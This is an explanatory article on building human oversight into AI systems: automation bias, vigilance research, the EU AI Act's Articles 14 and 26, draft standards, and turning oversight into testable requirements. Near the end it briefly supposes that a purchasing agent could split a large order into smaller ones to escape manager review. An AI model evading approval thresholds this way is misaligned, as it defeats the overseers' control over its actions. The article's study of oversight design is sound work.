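# Human oversight as a design requirement in AI software development

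## What human oversight is and where it enters development

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned work of monitoring the system in use and intervening to reduce the risks of using it. The person who does this work, the overseer, is sometimes also the system's user. Overseers work in radiology departments, hiring offices and air traffic control rooms. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. How well overseers can do their work depends a good deal on choices developers make while building the system.

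A radiologist on a night shift may read CT scans of the head that a program has already analysed. Where the program detects signs of bleeding inside the skull, it marks the region, attaches a probability and moves the scan up the queue. The radiologist can accept, ignore or override the mark, and signs the report in every case. Tools of this kind are in routine use. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed radiologists who have access to one in a national network for reading scans remotely.

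Two studies allow a rough estimate of the radiologist's work in checking an AI that flags bleeds. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency scans, of which 176 (about 4.5%) showed a bleed. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective study at several centres, the AI found 95.9% of bleeds and wrongly flagged 12.65% of the scans without one. The estimate is only rough because these rates come from different tools and different patients. At these rates, a thousand scans would contain about 45 bleeds, and the AI would flag 43 of them along with some 120 scans that show no bleed. The radiologist would have to dismiss nearly three false alarms for every real one and find the two missed bleeds among more than 830 unflagged scans.

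For this, the radiologist needs the program's developers to provide the original image next to the marked one, a probability that matches how often the program is right, a list of the kinds of scans it reads badly (those with patient movement, recent surgery, or calcium deposits that resemble blood), and an override that takes a click or two. The radiologist also needs enough time from the hospital, some of which is lost to the program's errors. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study in which a false flag added a median of 74 seconds to the reading of a scan. At 120 false flags per thousand scans, that adds roughly two and a half hours.

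Having both radiologists and an AI check for bleeds can be worth the extra work. In the prospective study, the AI detected all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found all 45 that the AI missed.

### A definition, two layers and a loop

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has named the overseers, trained them and given them a place in its structure, so a colleague who happens to spot an odd result is not exercising oversight. The work is often distributed over several people, levels or organisations. Oversight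 is effective to the degree that it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe, so signing every output is ineffective if the wrong outputs are approved as well.

How much an overseer must do to reduce harm varies. In a handover, the overseer takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection requires the overseer to notice a bad output and decide whether to override it. Synergy is the most demanding because the overseer must reject wrong outputs and accept correct ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance, well enough that person and system together do better than either alone. Synergy is possible in the bleed example, since no bleed was missed by both the radiologist and the system, but a radiologist who also overrode many correct flags would cancel the gain.

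Gaube and colleagues divide the arrangement into two layers. The task layer contains the job (finding bleeds on head scans), the AI system, any people who work with it, and the rules and routines around them. The oversight layer surrounds it and has parallel parts: the task of overseeing, the technology that supports it, the people assigned to it, and their organisation. The layers classify people by role, so the radiologist who uses the program belongs to the task layer and, when checking its output, to the oversight layer too. The separation usefully draws attention to the ways oversight technology can fail. A heat map can point to the wrong part of the image, and an audit log can have gaps.

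A four-step control loop runs between the layers. The radiologist monitors the program's marks against the image, assesses the risk to the patient if a mark is wrong, decides whether to override it, and intervenes by changing the report. The intervention alters the situation, and the radiologist starts monitoring again. Developers can support every step. Gaube and colleagues suggest displays that help people detect and interpret wrong outputs, tools that simulate the consequences of an error, clear guidelines on when to intervene, and channels for passing a problem to someone else.

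Much of what goes wrong can't be seen in a single case, so Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many outputs, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. In one of their examples, a program scores recorded job interviews. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager providing real-time oversight can disregard the score of one applicant with a bad recording. A technician who monitors scores over time can see that they have shifted for a whole group and stop the scoring module. A compliance officer judges whether the shift is a fairness problem and can demand a fix. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance monitoring as real-time, though in their radiology example it relies on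 periodic audits and incident notices.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) uses a narrower definition. It counts stopping a system, reversing a faulty decision and adjusting parameters as oversight, but excludes engineering decisions and the monitoring of system performance, even when the same person does all of them. The narrower definition keeps the overseer's duties clear. The wider one is probably more useful to people who build systems, because a developer who plans only for the person at the screen is unlikely to build the logs and trend reports that everyone else depends on.

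### Four conditions for an effective overseer

An organisation can fill every role in this scheme and still have ineffective oversight. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an overseer to reduce risks effectively: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each is necessary, and together they are enough.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Their plainest example of lacking this power is a stop button that does not work. A less obvious example would be a hospital where the program's flag automatically alerts the stroke team, so the radiologist's correction arrives after treatment has begun.

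Epistemic access means knowing enough to act well: what the system is doing, which risks are present, which interventions exist and what each would do. Suppose a software update makes the program unreliable on images from one of the hospital's scanners and nobody tells the radiologists. They can still override any mark, but they have no reason to check that scanner's images more closely.

An overseer has self-control when they can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues describe a person who supervises a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect. In either case, the overseer can fail to act even when the button works and the display is clear.

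The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the overseer wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for other interests. The paper's example of failure is a racist overseer of a university admission system who overrides high rankings for applicants of colour. Milder conflicts are likely to be more common. A hiring manager who must both guard against unfair scores and deliver the candidates who look strongest has two goals that can conflict. An overseer who has to file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand.

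Sterz and colleagues equate effective oversight with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. On this account, if developers build a system whose overseer cannot see the problem or cannot change the outcome, that overseer is not morally responsible for the harm, even if the organisation formally assigns them responsibility. People's own perceptions seem to fit this view. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

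An acknowledged weakness of the account is that what counts as "sufficient" causal power or "fitting" intentions depends on the context. The account also leaves open how much effectiveness is enough. A development team cannot test whether causal power is "sufficient" until somebody sets a threshold.

Their list of influences on the four conditions links technical features, such as intervention options and understandable outputs, only to causal power and epistemic access. It links self-control and intentions only to the person and the working environment. This division seems too strict, because developers decide how often an alert sounds and how many fields an override form has, and those choices also affect attention and willingness to intervene.

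### Why adding a person does not by itself give control

Even a competent and well-meaning overseer has limits that psychologists have studied for decades. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies of it and describe two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when a program marks a calcium deposit as a bleed and the radiologist reports a bleed. An error of omission is failing to act because no alert came, as when the program leaves a scan unmarked and the radiologist moves on too quickly.

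Laziness is a poor explanation for this. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to spend attention elsewhere when a system is nearly always right, and that a long run without bad consequences can turn this habit into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A more accurate system can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. Romeo and Conti add that the harder an output is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it too much. Expertise helps only in part. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which even very experienced radiologists rated far fewer mammograms correctly when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category.

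*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which people do not consult contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. A design that puts the evidence in front of the overseer may help with the weak form, but it is unlikely to do much for the strong form, where the person already knows of it.

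The other limit is vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to study why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar. His experiments showed that detection declines with time on watch, and that the decline was robust after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth had already found that a break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, and that urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. An instruction to "remain alert" in a user manual is therefore a weak safeguard, and planned breaks and feedback have better evidence.

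Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. Watchers may become worse at telling targets from everything else, become more reluctant to report a target when unsure, or stop looking for stretches of time. Klein and Feltmate describe a meta-analysis of 42 studies that found real losses in the ability to discriminate, and a later argument that such losses can be an artefact of tasks with very few false alarms. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its explanation an open problem. Laboratory tasks of this sort, with faint flashes and small jumps of a clock hand, also differ from real work. A radiologist who must report on every scan has more to do than a radar watcher. The findings probably apply better to someone who watches a dashboard or a fleet of vehicles, where the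 correct action for hours is to do nothing.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined what these limits mean for system design in industrial plants and flight decks, where automatic control did the routine work and a human operator stood by for emergencies. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, often with little thought given to how to support the operator in doing them.

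Those leftover tasks are hard, and automation makes them harder. Skills fade without practice, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be inexperienced by the time the system fails, when the job calls for more skill than usual. The operator also lacks knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a person who suddenly takes over from a machine has to act on minimal information. Remedies can fail too. Plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. The last irony Bainbridge lists is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

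Bainbridge's most serious objection to monitoring is that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because, if human judgement was inadequate for making the decisions, the operator has no clear basis for rejecting one.

The argument is strong where the computer applies fully specified rules faster than anyone can follow, but weaker where person and machine err on different cases. A useful overseer must be right often enough where the system is wrong and able to tell which cases those are, but need not be better than the system overall. The radiologists in the prospective study met the first requirement, and their overall record was also better than the AI's. As systems improve, the difficulty becomes identifying the cases they get wrong.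 *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded in 2012 that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Oversight decisions across the development lifecycle

If the problems start with the tasks that designers leave to people, the solution has to start with the designers too. Overseers work mostly at run time, while the system operates. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes the 2025 research seminar from which the framework of Gaube and colleagues grew. In one talk, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg placed oversight activities at run time or at a later inspection time, with technical decisions at design time supporting both. A development lifecycle has finer stages than these, and each involves its own decision about oversight.

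| Stage | Decision about oversight | In the head-scan example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | Which risks a person should reduce, and whether a person can do so in the time available | A radiologist must be able to catch a missed bleed before the report goes out |
| Design | Who oversees what, with which information and which controls | The radiologist gets the image, the mark and an override; a safety officer gets trends |
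| Building | Which signals the system records and makes visible | The program logs each output, each override and its own software version |
| Testing | What level of oversight performance is good enough, and who takes part in the trial | Radiologists read scans under realistic time pressure, with known errors among the outputs |
| Release | What instructions, known limits and training the overseers receive, and what authority they hold | The hospital names its overseers and tells them which scans the program handles badly |
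| Operation | Who reviews the patterns, how often, and what triggers a pause | Senior radiologists review clusters of overrides every month |
| Change | Which changes reopen the earlier decisions | An update alters the rate of flags, so the team repeats the trial |
| Retirement | How people carry on without the system, and who keeps its records | Radiologists go back to ordering the queue themselves |

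The provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, usually shares these decisions with the deployer, which uses it. In Lauber-Rönsberg's account of the AI Act, the provider determines the oversight measures and either builds them into the system or leaves them to the deployer to carry out. The deployer then assigns people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and supports them. Each organisation knows something the other doesn't: the provider knows where the program fails, and the hospital knows how busy the night shift is. Unless they exchange that knowledge before release, the provider has to guess at the overseer's working conditions when designing the system.

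Early decisions are also the hardest to correct. A hospital cannot look for patterns in overrides that the program never logged. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Those methods and that speed depend on the architecture, so a team that waits until it is building the interface to consider them has in effect already chosen them.

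Sometimes it is clear at the requirements stage that no human could oversee a system effectively. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge advised relying on an automatic response, and not building the plant at all if no reliable response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that real-time human oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents, and that developers may have to set limits before deployment on what the agents can do.

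When an overseer can do the job, the first design will rarely be right. Langer and colleagues hold that teams can achieve effective oversight only iteratively, by revising the design based on what they learn from its use. If the monthly review shows radiologists overriding the same false mark on scans taken after surgery, the team needs to add a requirement about those scans to the next version, then run another trial with the radiologists.

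## What European law and draft standards ask developers to build

The EU's AI Act makes some of these design decisions legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can qualify under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, or Annex I, which lists product-safety laws. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. A program that scores job interviews would fall under Annex III, while the program that flags bleeds on head scans would normally fall under Annex I as a medical device.

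Article 14 tells the provider what to design, and Article 26 tells the deployer how to use it.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, requires high-risk systems, including their interfaces, to be designed and developed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A provider therefore can't comply just by telling customers to monitor the output. The article sets no threshold for "effectively", and neither does the account by Sterz and colleagues.

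Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the intended use and in any misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Suppose a hospital buys a bleed detector meant only to reorder the queue of scans, and its busy staff start to treat unflagged scans as clear. The provider could probably have foreseen that misuse. Under the same paragraph, oversight matters most for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A provider should not rely on a human check instead of fixing errors it could have fixed.

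Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider must identify all of these measures before release. It builds them into the system where technically feasible, leaves them to the deployer, or does both. For example, a program could have a built-in measure that prevents a radiologist from signing a report before opening the original image, and the hospital, as deployer, could have senior radiologists review overrides every month. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have operational constraints that they cannot override.

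*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, explains that the provider must verify oversight measures as part of risk management, describe them in the instructions for use, and include an assessment of them in the technical documentation.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

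| Point | What overseers must be able to do | What the radiologist might need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | A list of the scans it reads badly, and a notice when its rate of flags shifts |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Training on real cases in which the mark was wrong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A probability that matches how often the program is right |
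| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A quick override, and the hospital's permission to use it |
| (e) | Intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state | A switch that turns off the flags and restores the normal queue |

Points (a) and (c) correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and points (d) and (e) to causal power. Point (b) is the weakest of the five because it only requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias. VDE's summary lists it as "Prevention of automation bias", which goes further than the text. Knowing about the bias does not give an overseer the time or the evidence to catch a wrong output. A provider could arguably satisfy point (b) by adding one line to the manual and still fail paragraph 1, which requires effective oversight.

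Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Whether they work separately can greatly affect how many false matches get through. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their errors are independent, both will confirm one in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and goes along with it, the rate stays close to one in ten. Reviewers who work separately can still make the same mistake, since both see the same blurred image and the same suggested name.

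The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are obvious users of this technology, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

### What the deployer must add

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the hospital or employer that uses the system. It must follow the provider's instructions, use them to monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.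 Before introducing a high-risk system at work, employers must tell workers and their representatives.

Several of these duties depend on what the provider has built. If the provider leaves the override rate out of the instructions, the hospital may not think to monitor it. The hospital also can't readily suspend a program if its radiologists have no other way to order the queue. The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Six months of logs are too few to reveal a slow drift in performance over a year, so a provider who expects such drift should recommend keeping them longer.

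Neither article specifies how much time an overseer should have for each case. "Support" could include time, but Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. The provider can state how long a proper check takes, but the hospital decides how many radiologists work the night shift. This seems to be the biggest gap in the division of labour, given how much false flags can slow a radiologist down.

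### When the duties apply

These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The interview-scoring program would therefore have to comply eight months before the bleed detector.

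Sources differ on when the EU adopted this amendment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The regulation cites a Parliament position of 16 June and a Council decision of 29 June, and is dated 8 July, when the two institutions signed it. The regulation is the better authority, and the May date may be a mistake for 29 June. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

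The October timeline gives the same two deadlines for high-risk systems. The only milestone scheduled since then fell on 2 December 2026. It introduced bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and a transparency duty for older systems that generate synthetic content, but it did not affect oversight requirements.

Under the amendment, the Act applies to a high-risk system placed on the market before the relevant deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older bleed detector that was not designed for oversight, until an update changes its design enough for Article 14 to apply. This gives providers a reason to delay major updates, including ones that would help overseers.

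The amendment removes machinery from the group of products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment is more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time. This looks right for oversight, because the Commission's consolidated text marks no change to Article 14. Developers who found the article vague in 2024 will find it equally vague now. The delay will help mainly if usable standards arrive before the new deadlines.

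### The draft European standard on human oversight

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the EU cites in its Official Journal. A provider who follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. According to the European Parliament, they missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

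The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3:2026. The German standards body published it on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry, when outsiders can comment, closed on 7 October. As recently as February, VDE expected oversight to share a standard with logging and transparency, but it now has its own part. A scope statement in *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, describes a document for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

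DIN sells the full draft of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), but anyone can read the contents list. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, though not what it requires on each.

It begins with risk management. A provider would identify risk scenarios, consider a "reaction timeframe", and select and document measures. The timeframe is presumably the time a person has to act before harm occurs. For a bleed that the program missed, that might be the time until the report goes out. For an autonomous vehicle heading towards a pedestrian, it might be a second or two. A separate heading covers cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time. Requiring developers to say openly when a human check can't work would be useful. Other headings cover overload and conflict, and reviewing who has which oversight task.

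The draft then sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review can reveal that a program often misreads scans taken after surgery, but too late for the patients already affected. An alert helps only if something detects the problem, and a bleed detector that misses a bleed will not raise one. Continuous monitoring could catch either kind of failure, but it requires people to stay attentive for long periods, which the vigilance research shows they do badly. Most systems will probably need some combination of these measures.

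The draft appears to go further than Article 14 on automation bias, with one heading on awareness of the bias and another on testing for it. A test, unlike a warning in the manual, could show that overseers accept too many wrong outputs. Both headings and the start of the next topic fall on the same page, so the passage on testing must be shorter than a page and is unlikely to contain much detail on how to run a trial.

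The draft also has headings for four functions that let a person intervene: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. These closely follow points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4). For measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, the draft has a heading on "limitations on residual risk", which suggests a cap on how much risk a provider may pass on. The part on remote biometric identification covers technical measures to prevent unreviewed outputs and mechanisms to keep reviewers independent, on which the value of a two-person check depends.

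None of this is settled. Comments from the enquiry could change the draft, and the standard will give no presumption of compliance until the EU cites a final version. To speed up AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) have adopted an exceptional procedure that lets a draft skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. They would then address the comments in the next version, so a first edition could be published with known problems. It is unclear whether the oversight standard will take this route. In the meantime, the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, gives guidance on Article 14.

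ISO and IEC are also drafting an international document, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC 42105. It applies to organisations of all types and to the whole life cycle of a system, and it extends an earlier technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200. Its latest listed stage is a twelve-week ballot on the draft, which opened on 24 November 2025. The German enquiry on the draft ended on 16 February 2026. The document offers guidance, so even a final version would not by itself give a provider the legal presumption that a harmonised European standard does.

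### How California defines a human reviewer

California's privacy regulator took a different approach in its rules on automated decisions, finalised in September 2025. The rules apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in significant decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. They do not apply if someone who knows how to interpret and use the output reviews and analyses it, together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that already use such tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

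California's definition is stricter than Article 14 in one respect. It requires the reviewer to analyse the output and the other relevant information, whereas Article 14 requires only that the system enable overseers to do their work. But in California, a reviewer who meets the definition frees the business from duties such as giving notice and offering an opt-out, so a business has an incentive to appoint one in name only. In the EU, the duty to design for oversight applies to high-risk systems, and appointing a reviewer does not remove it.

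The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose views are not binding, would ask for more than either. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) describes the committee's September 2026 report. The committee holds that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. To meet the committee's standard, developers might have to hide a candidate's score until the hiring manager has recorded a first opinion.

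### Ben Green's objection

All these rules assume that a suitably equipped person can oversee an algorithm. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green cites evidence that people tend to defer to algorithms that are wrong and, when they do override, often override outputs that were right. Telling officials to use their judgement does not change this, and explaining the output has not reliably helped. Green concludes that people cannot perform the functions that oversight policies give them.

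Oversight rules may then do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. For example, a welfare agency might want to buy an error-prone tool for detecting fraud. The public would probably object if the tool cut off benefits by itself. Once the agency promises that a caseworker will make the final decision, the purchase looks acceptable, even though the tool is no more accurate and the caseworker may confirm nearly every case it flags.

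The promise of human oversight also shifts blame onto the person doing the overseeing. When the tool wrongly flags a family, the agency can blame the caseworker who signed the decision, while the vendor that built the tool and the managers who chose it escape scrutiny. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Sterz and colleagues would not hold a caseworker responsible for an error they had no way of seeing, but this view offers the caseworker little protection in a disciplinary hearing.

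Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show empirically that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

### Replies to Green

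Defenders of the AI Act can point out that Article 14 adds human oversight to requirements for risk management, data and accuracy, so the overseer is not the main safeguard. Paragraph 2 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after those requirements are met. Green's worry about legitimacy applies more directly to the Californian approach, where having a reviewer exempts a business from the rules, but it also applies to some extent in Europe. The Act requires certain deployers, including public bodies, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe the oversight measures but need not show that they work, and no public vote or approval follows.

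Another reply is that people in the loop do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, distinguishes several roles, including protecting the dignity of the person affected, justifying a decision and slowing a process down. A benefits claimant may reasonably want a person to hear their case even if that person is no more accurate than the machine. This is a good reason to keep people involved in some decisions, but it doesn't justify a law that relies on them to reduce risk. It may even support Green's argument, if a sympathetic caseworker makes claimants less likely to challenge a bad system.

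The evidence on performance is also more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. The radiologists in the prospective study of head scans caught the AI's misses. They had the original images, long training and a task they could do without the program. A caseworker predicting fraud from a short file has none of these advantages and may never learn which predictions were wrong. Green's pessimism seems well founded for the caseworker but too strong for the radiologist. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) treat effectiveness as something to test in context, and weigh the resources this takes against the use of checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective.

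Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight policies often fail to prevent harm or settle who is accountable, but argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the people around a system as well as on one person's relationship with the machine. A caseworker who can take a doubtful case to a colleague, and who hears from the families affected, is in a better position than one who works alone with a score. Interface design can't create such relationships, though developers can build channels that support them.

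Some financial regulators are also moving towards Green's position. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider retaining overall accountability more important than keeping a human in the loop. If a bank's managers are accountable for its lending model no matter who approved each loan, they have less to gain from adding a powerless reviewer.

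Green designed his alternative for public agencies, and it is hard to see how democratic approval would work for a private employer's hiring software. A public review can also legitimise a flawed system, particularly if the reviewers have to rely on the agency's own account of it.

The demand for evidence is easier to separate from the rest of the proposal, and nothing in Article 14 prevents it. Before building the system, a provider could decide how many wrong outputs the overseers must catch. It could then test the design with them and stop counting human oversight as a safeguard if they catch too few.

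## Turning oversight into requirements that can be tested

A requirement describes what a system or the people who work with it must do, precisely enough that someone can check whether they do it. "A radiologist must oversee the program" is too vague to test. A hospital could satisfy it by putting a radiologist's name on a rota, and a tester wouldn't know what to measure.

Some guidance on the AI Act has assessors check human oversight without testing it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's duties down into activities for an assessor. It separates controls, which check processes, documents and safeguards, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. Of its seven activities for human agency and oversight, three concern users' consent and preferences. The other four include confirming that an operator can take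 control at any time and that tamper-evident logs exist. All seven are controls, whereas five of the seven activities for technical robustness are tests. An assessor who followed the list would stress-test the software but could still approve a system used by radiologists who never notice its wrong outputs. Buscemi and colleagues regard controls and tests as complementary and don't claim that their list is complete, so a development team can add the missing tests.

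### From a duty to a requirement

To write such a test, a team can work through six steps for each way the system could cause harm.

1. Describe the risk scenario: what the system gets wrong, in which circumstances, and whom this harms.
2. Name the overseer, and say what that person may do without asking anyone.
3. State the cue, meaning the information that shows this overseer that something is wrong.
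4. State the action that averts the harm.
5. Compare the time between the error and the harm with the time the overseer needs.
6. Set a pass mark: how often the overseer must succeed, and in what kind of trial, before the team counts on them.

The scenario comes first because the other answers depend on it. For example, the interview-scoring program needs different overseers, with different cues, for a single bad recording and for a drop in a whole group's scores.

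Most designs probably run into trouble at the third and fourth steps. Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for successful monitoring: the overseer must receive the information in time, notice it, and interpret it correctly. For intervening, they add that the overseer must be able to act, which takes permission, skill and willingness, and that the action must be feasible at that moment. If a technician reads Friday's error log on Monday, the information arrives too late for anyone the employer rejected on Friday evening.

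*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a working paper on AI agents that act through software tools, works through one such translation from law to code. Its example is an agent that places purchase orders for a company. The company interprets Article 14 as a rule that large orders wait for a manager, who approves, denies or changes them within a set time. With its lawyers and the responsible business managers, it sets the threshold at €50,000 and the time limit at 600 seconds. Software can then test the rule before each action by checking whether the agent is about to create a purchase order of at least €50,000. If so, the system suspends the order and sends it to the procurement managers. The system denies the order if nobody answers within 600 seconds, and it records every step.

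A tester can check in an afternoon that an order for €49,999 goes through, one for €50,000 stops, and one that nobody answers fails after ten minutes. But these checks don't assess the manager's decisions, so a manager who approved every order within four seconds would still pass. An agent could also avoid review by splitting a €90,000 purchase into two orders of €45,000. Besanson acknowledges that a system can follow its written rules perfectly even when those rules misread the law. The pass mark in step six therefore has to cover the person's decisions as well as the software's behaviour.

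### Writing down who oversees what

A team needs an overview of who is involved before it can name an overseer for each scenario. Gaube and colleagues offer a documentation template for this overview, based on the task layer, oversight layer and control loop of their framework. One of their worked examples is a program that scores recorded job interviews.

| Part of the template | What the team describes | Entry in the hiring case |
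| --- | --- | --- |
| Task layer | The task, the AI system, the people who use it, the organisation | The program rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100, and a hiring manager decides whom to invite |
| Oversight layer | The oversight task, its technology, its personnel, its organisation | A warning tool tracks audio quality and transcription errors |
| Oversight process | How overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene | The hiring manager ignores the score and assesses the applicant independently |

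The team first chooses which kinds of oversight (real-time, systemic or compliance) matter to its project and marks the parts it is responsible for. It then fills in the oversight layer and the process separately for each kind. The instructions allow teams to skip or add fields, because the purpose is to reveal design flaws.

In the hiring case, the exercise exposed a risk that responsibility would diffuse across two designated overseers. According to the completed form, a technician who sees scores shift for a group of applicants may stop the scoring module, and so may a compliance officer. Under "decision protocols", the form leaves both to act on their training, duties and discretion. If transcription errors doubled for one group, each could reasonably wait for the other to act. Writing down which of them stops the module, and at what error rate, would fix this.

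The form includes no such number and no times. It lists the risk that overseers may miss bad scores because there are many applicants and little time, but it doesn't estimate the number of applicants or the time available. With, say, 300 applicants and ten minutes of video each, watching everything would take 50 hours. This calculation would show a team that the hiring manager can't check every score against the recording.

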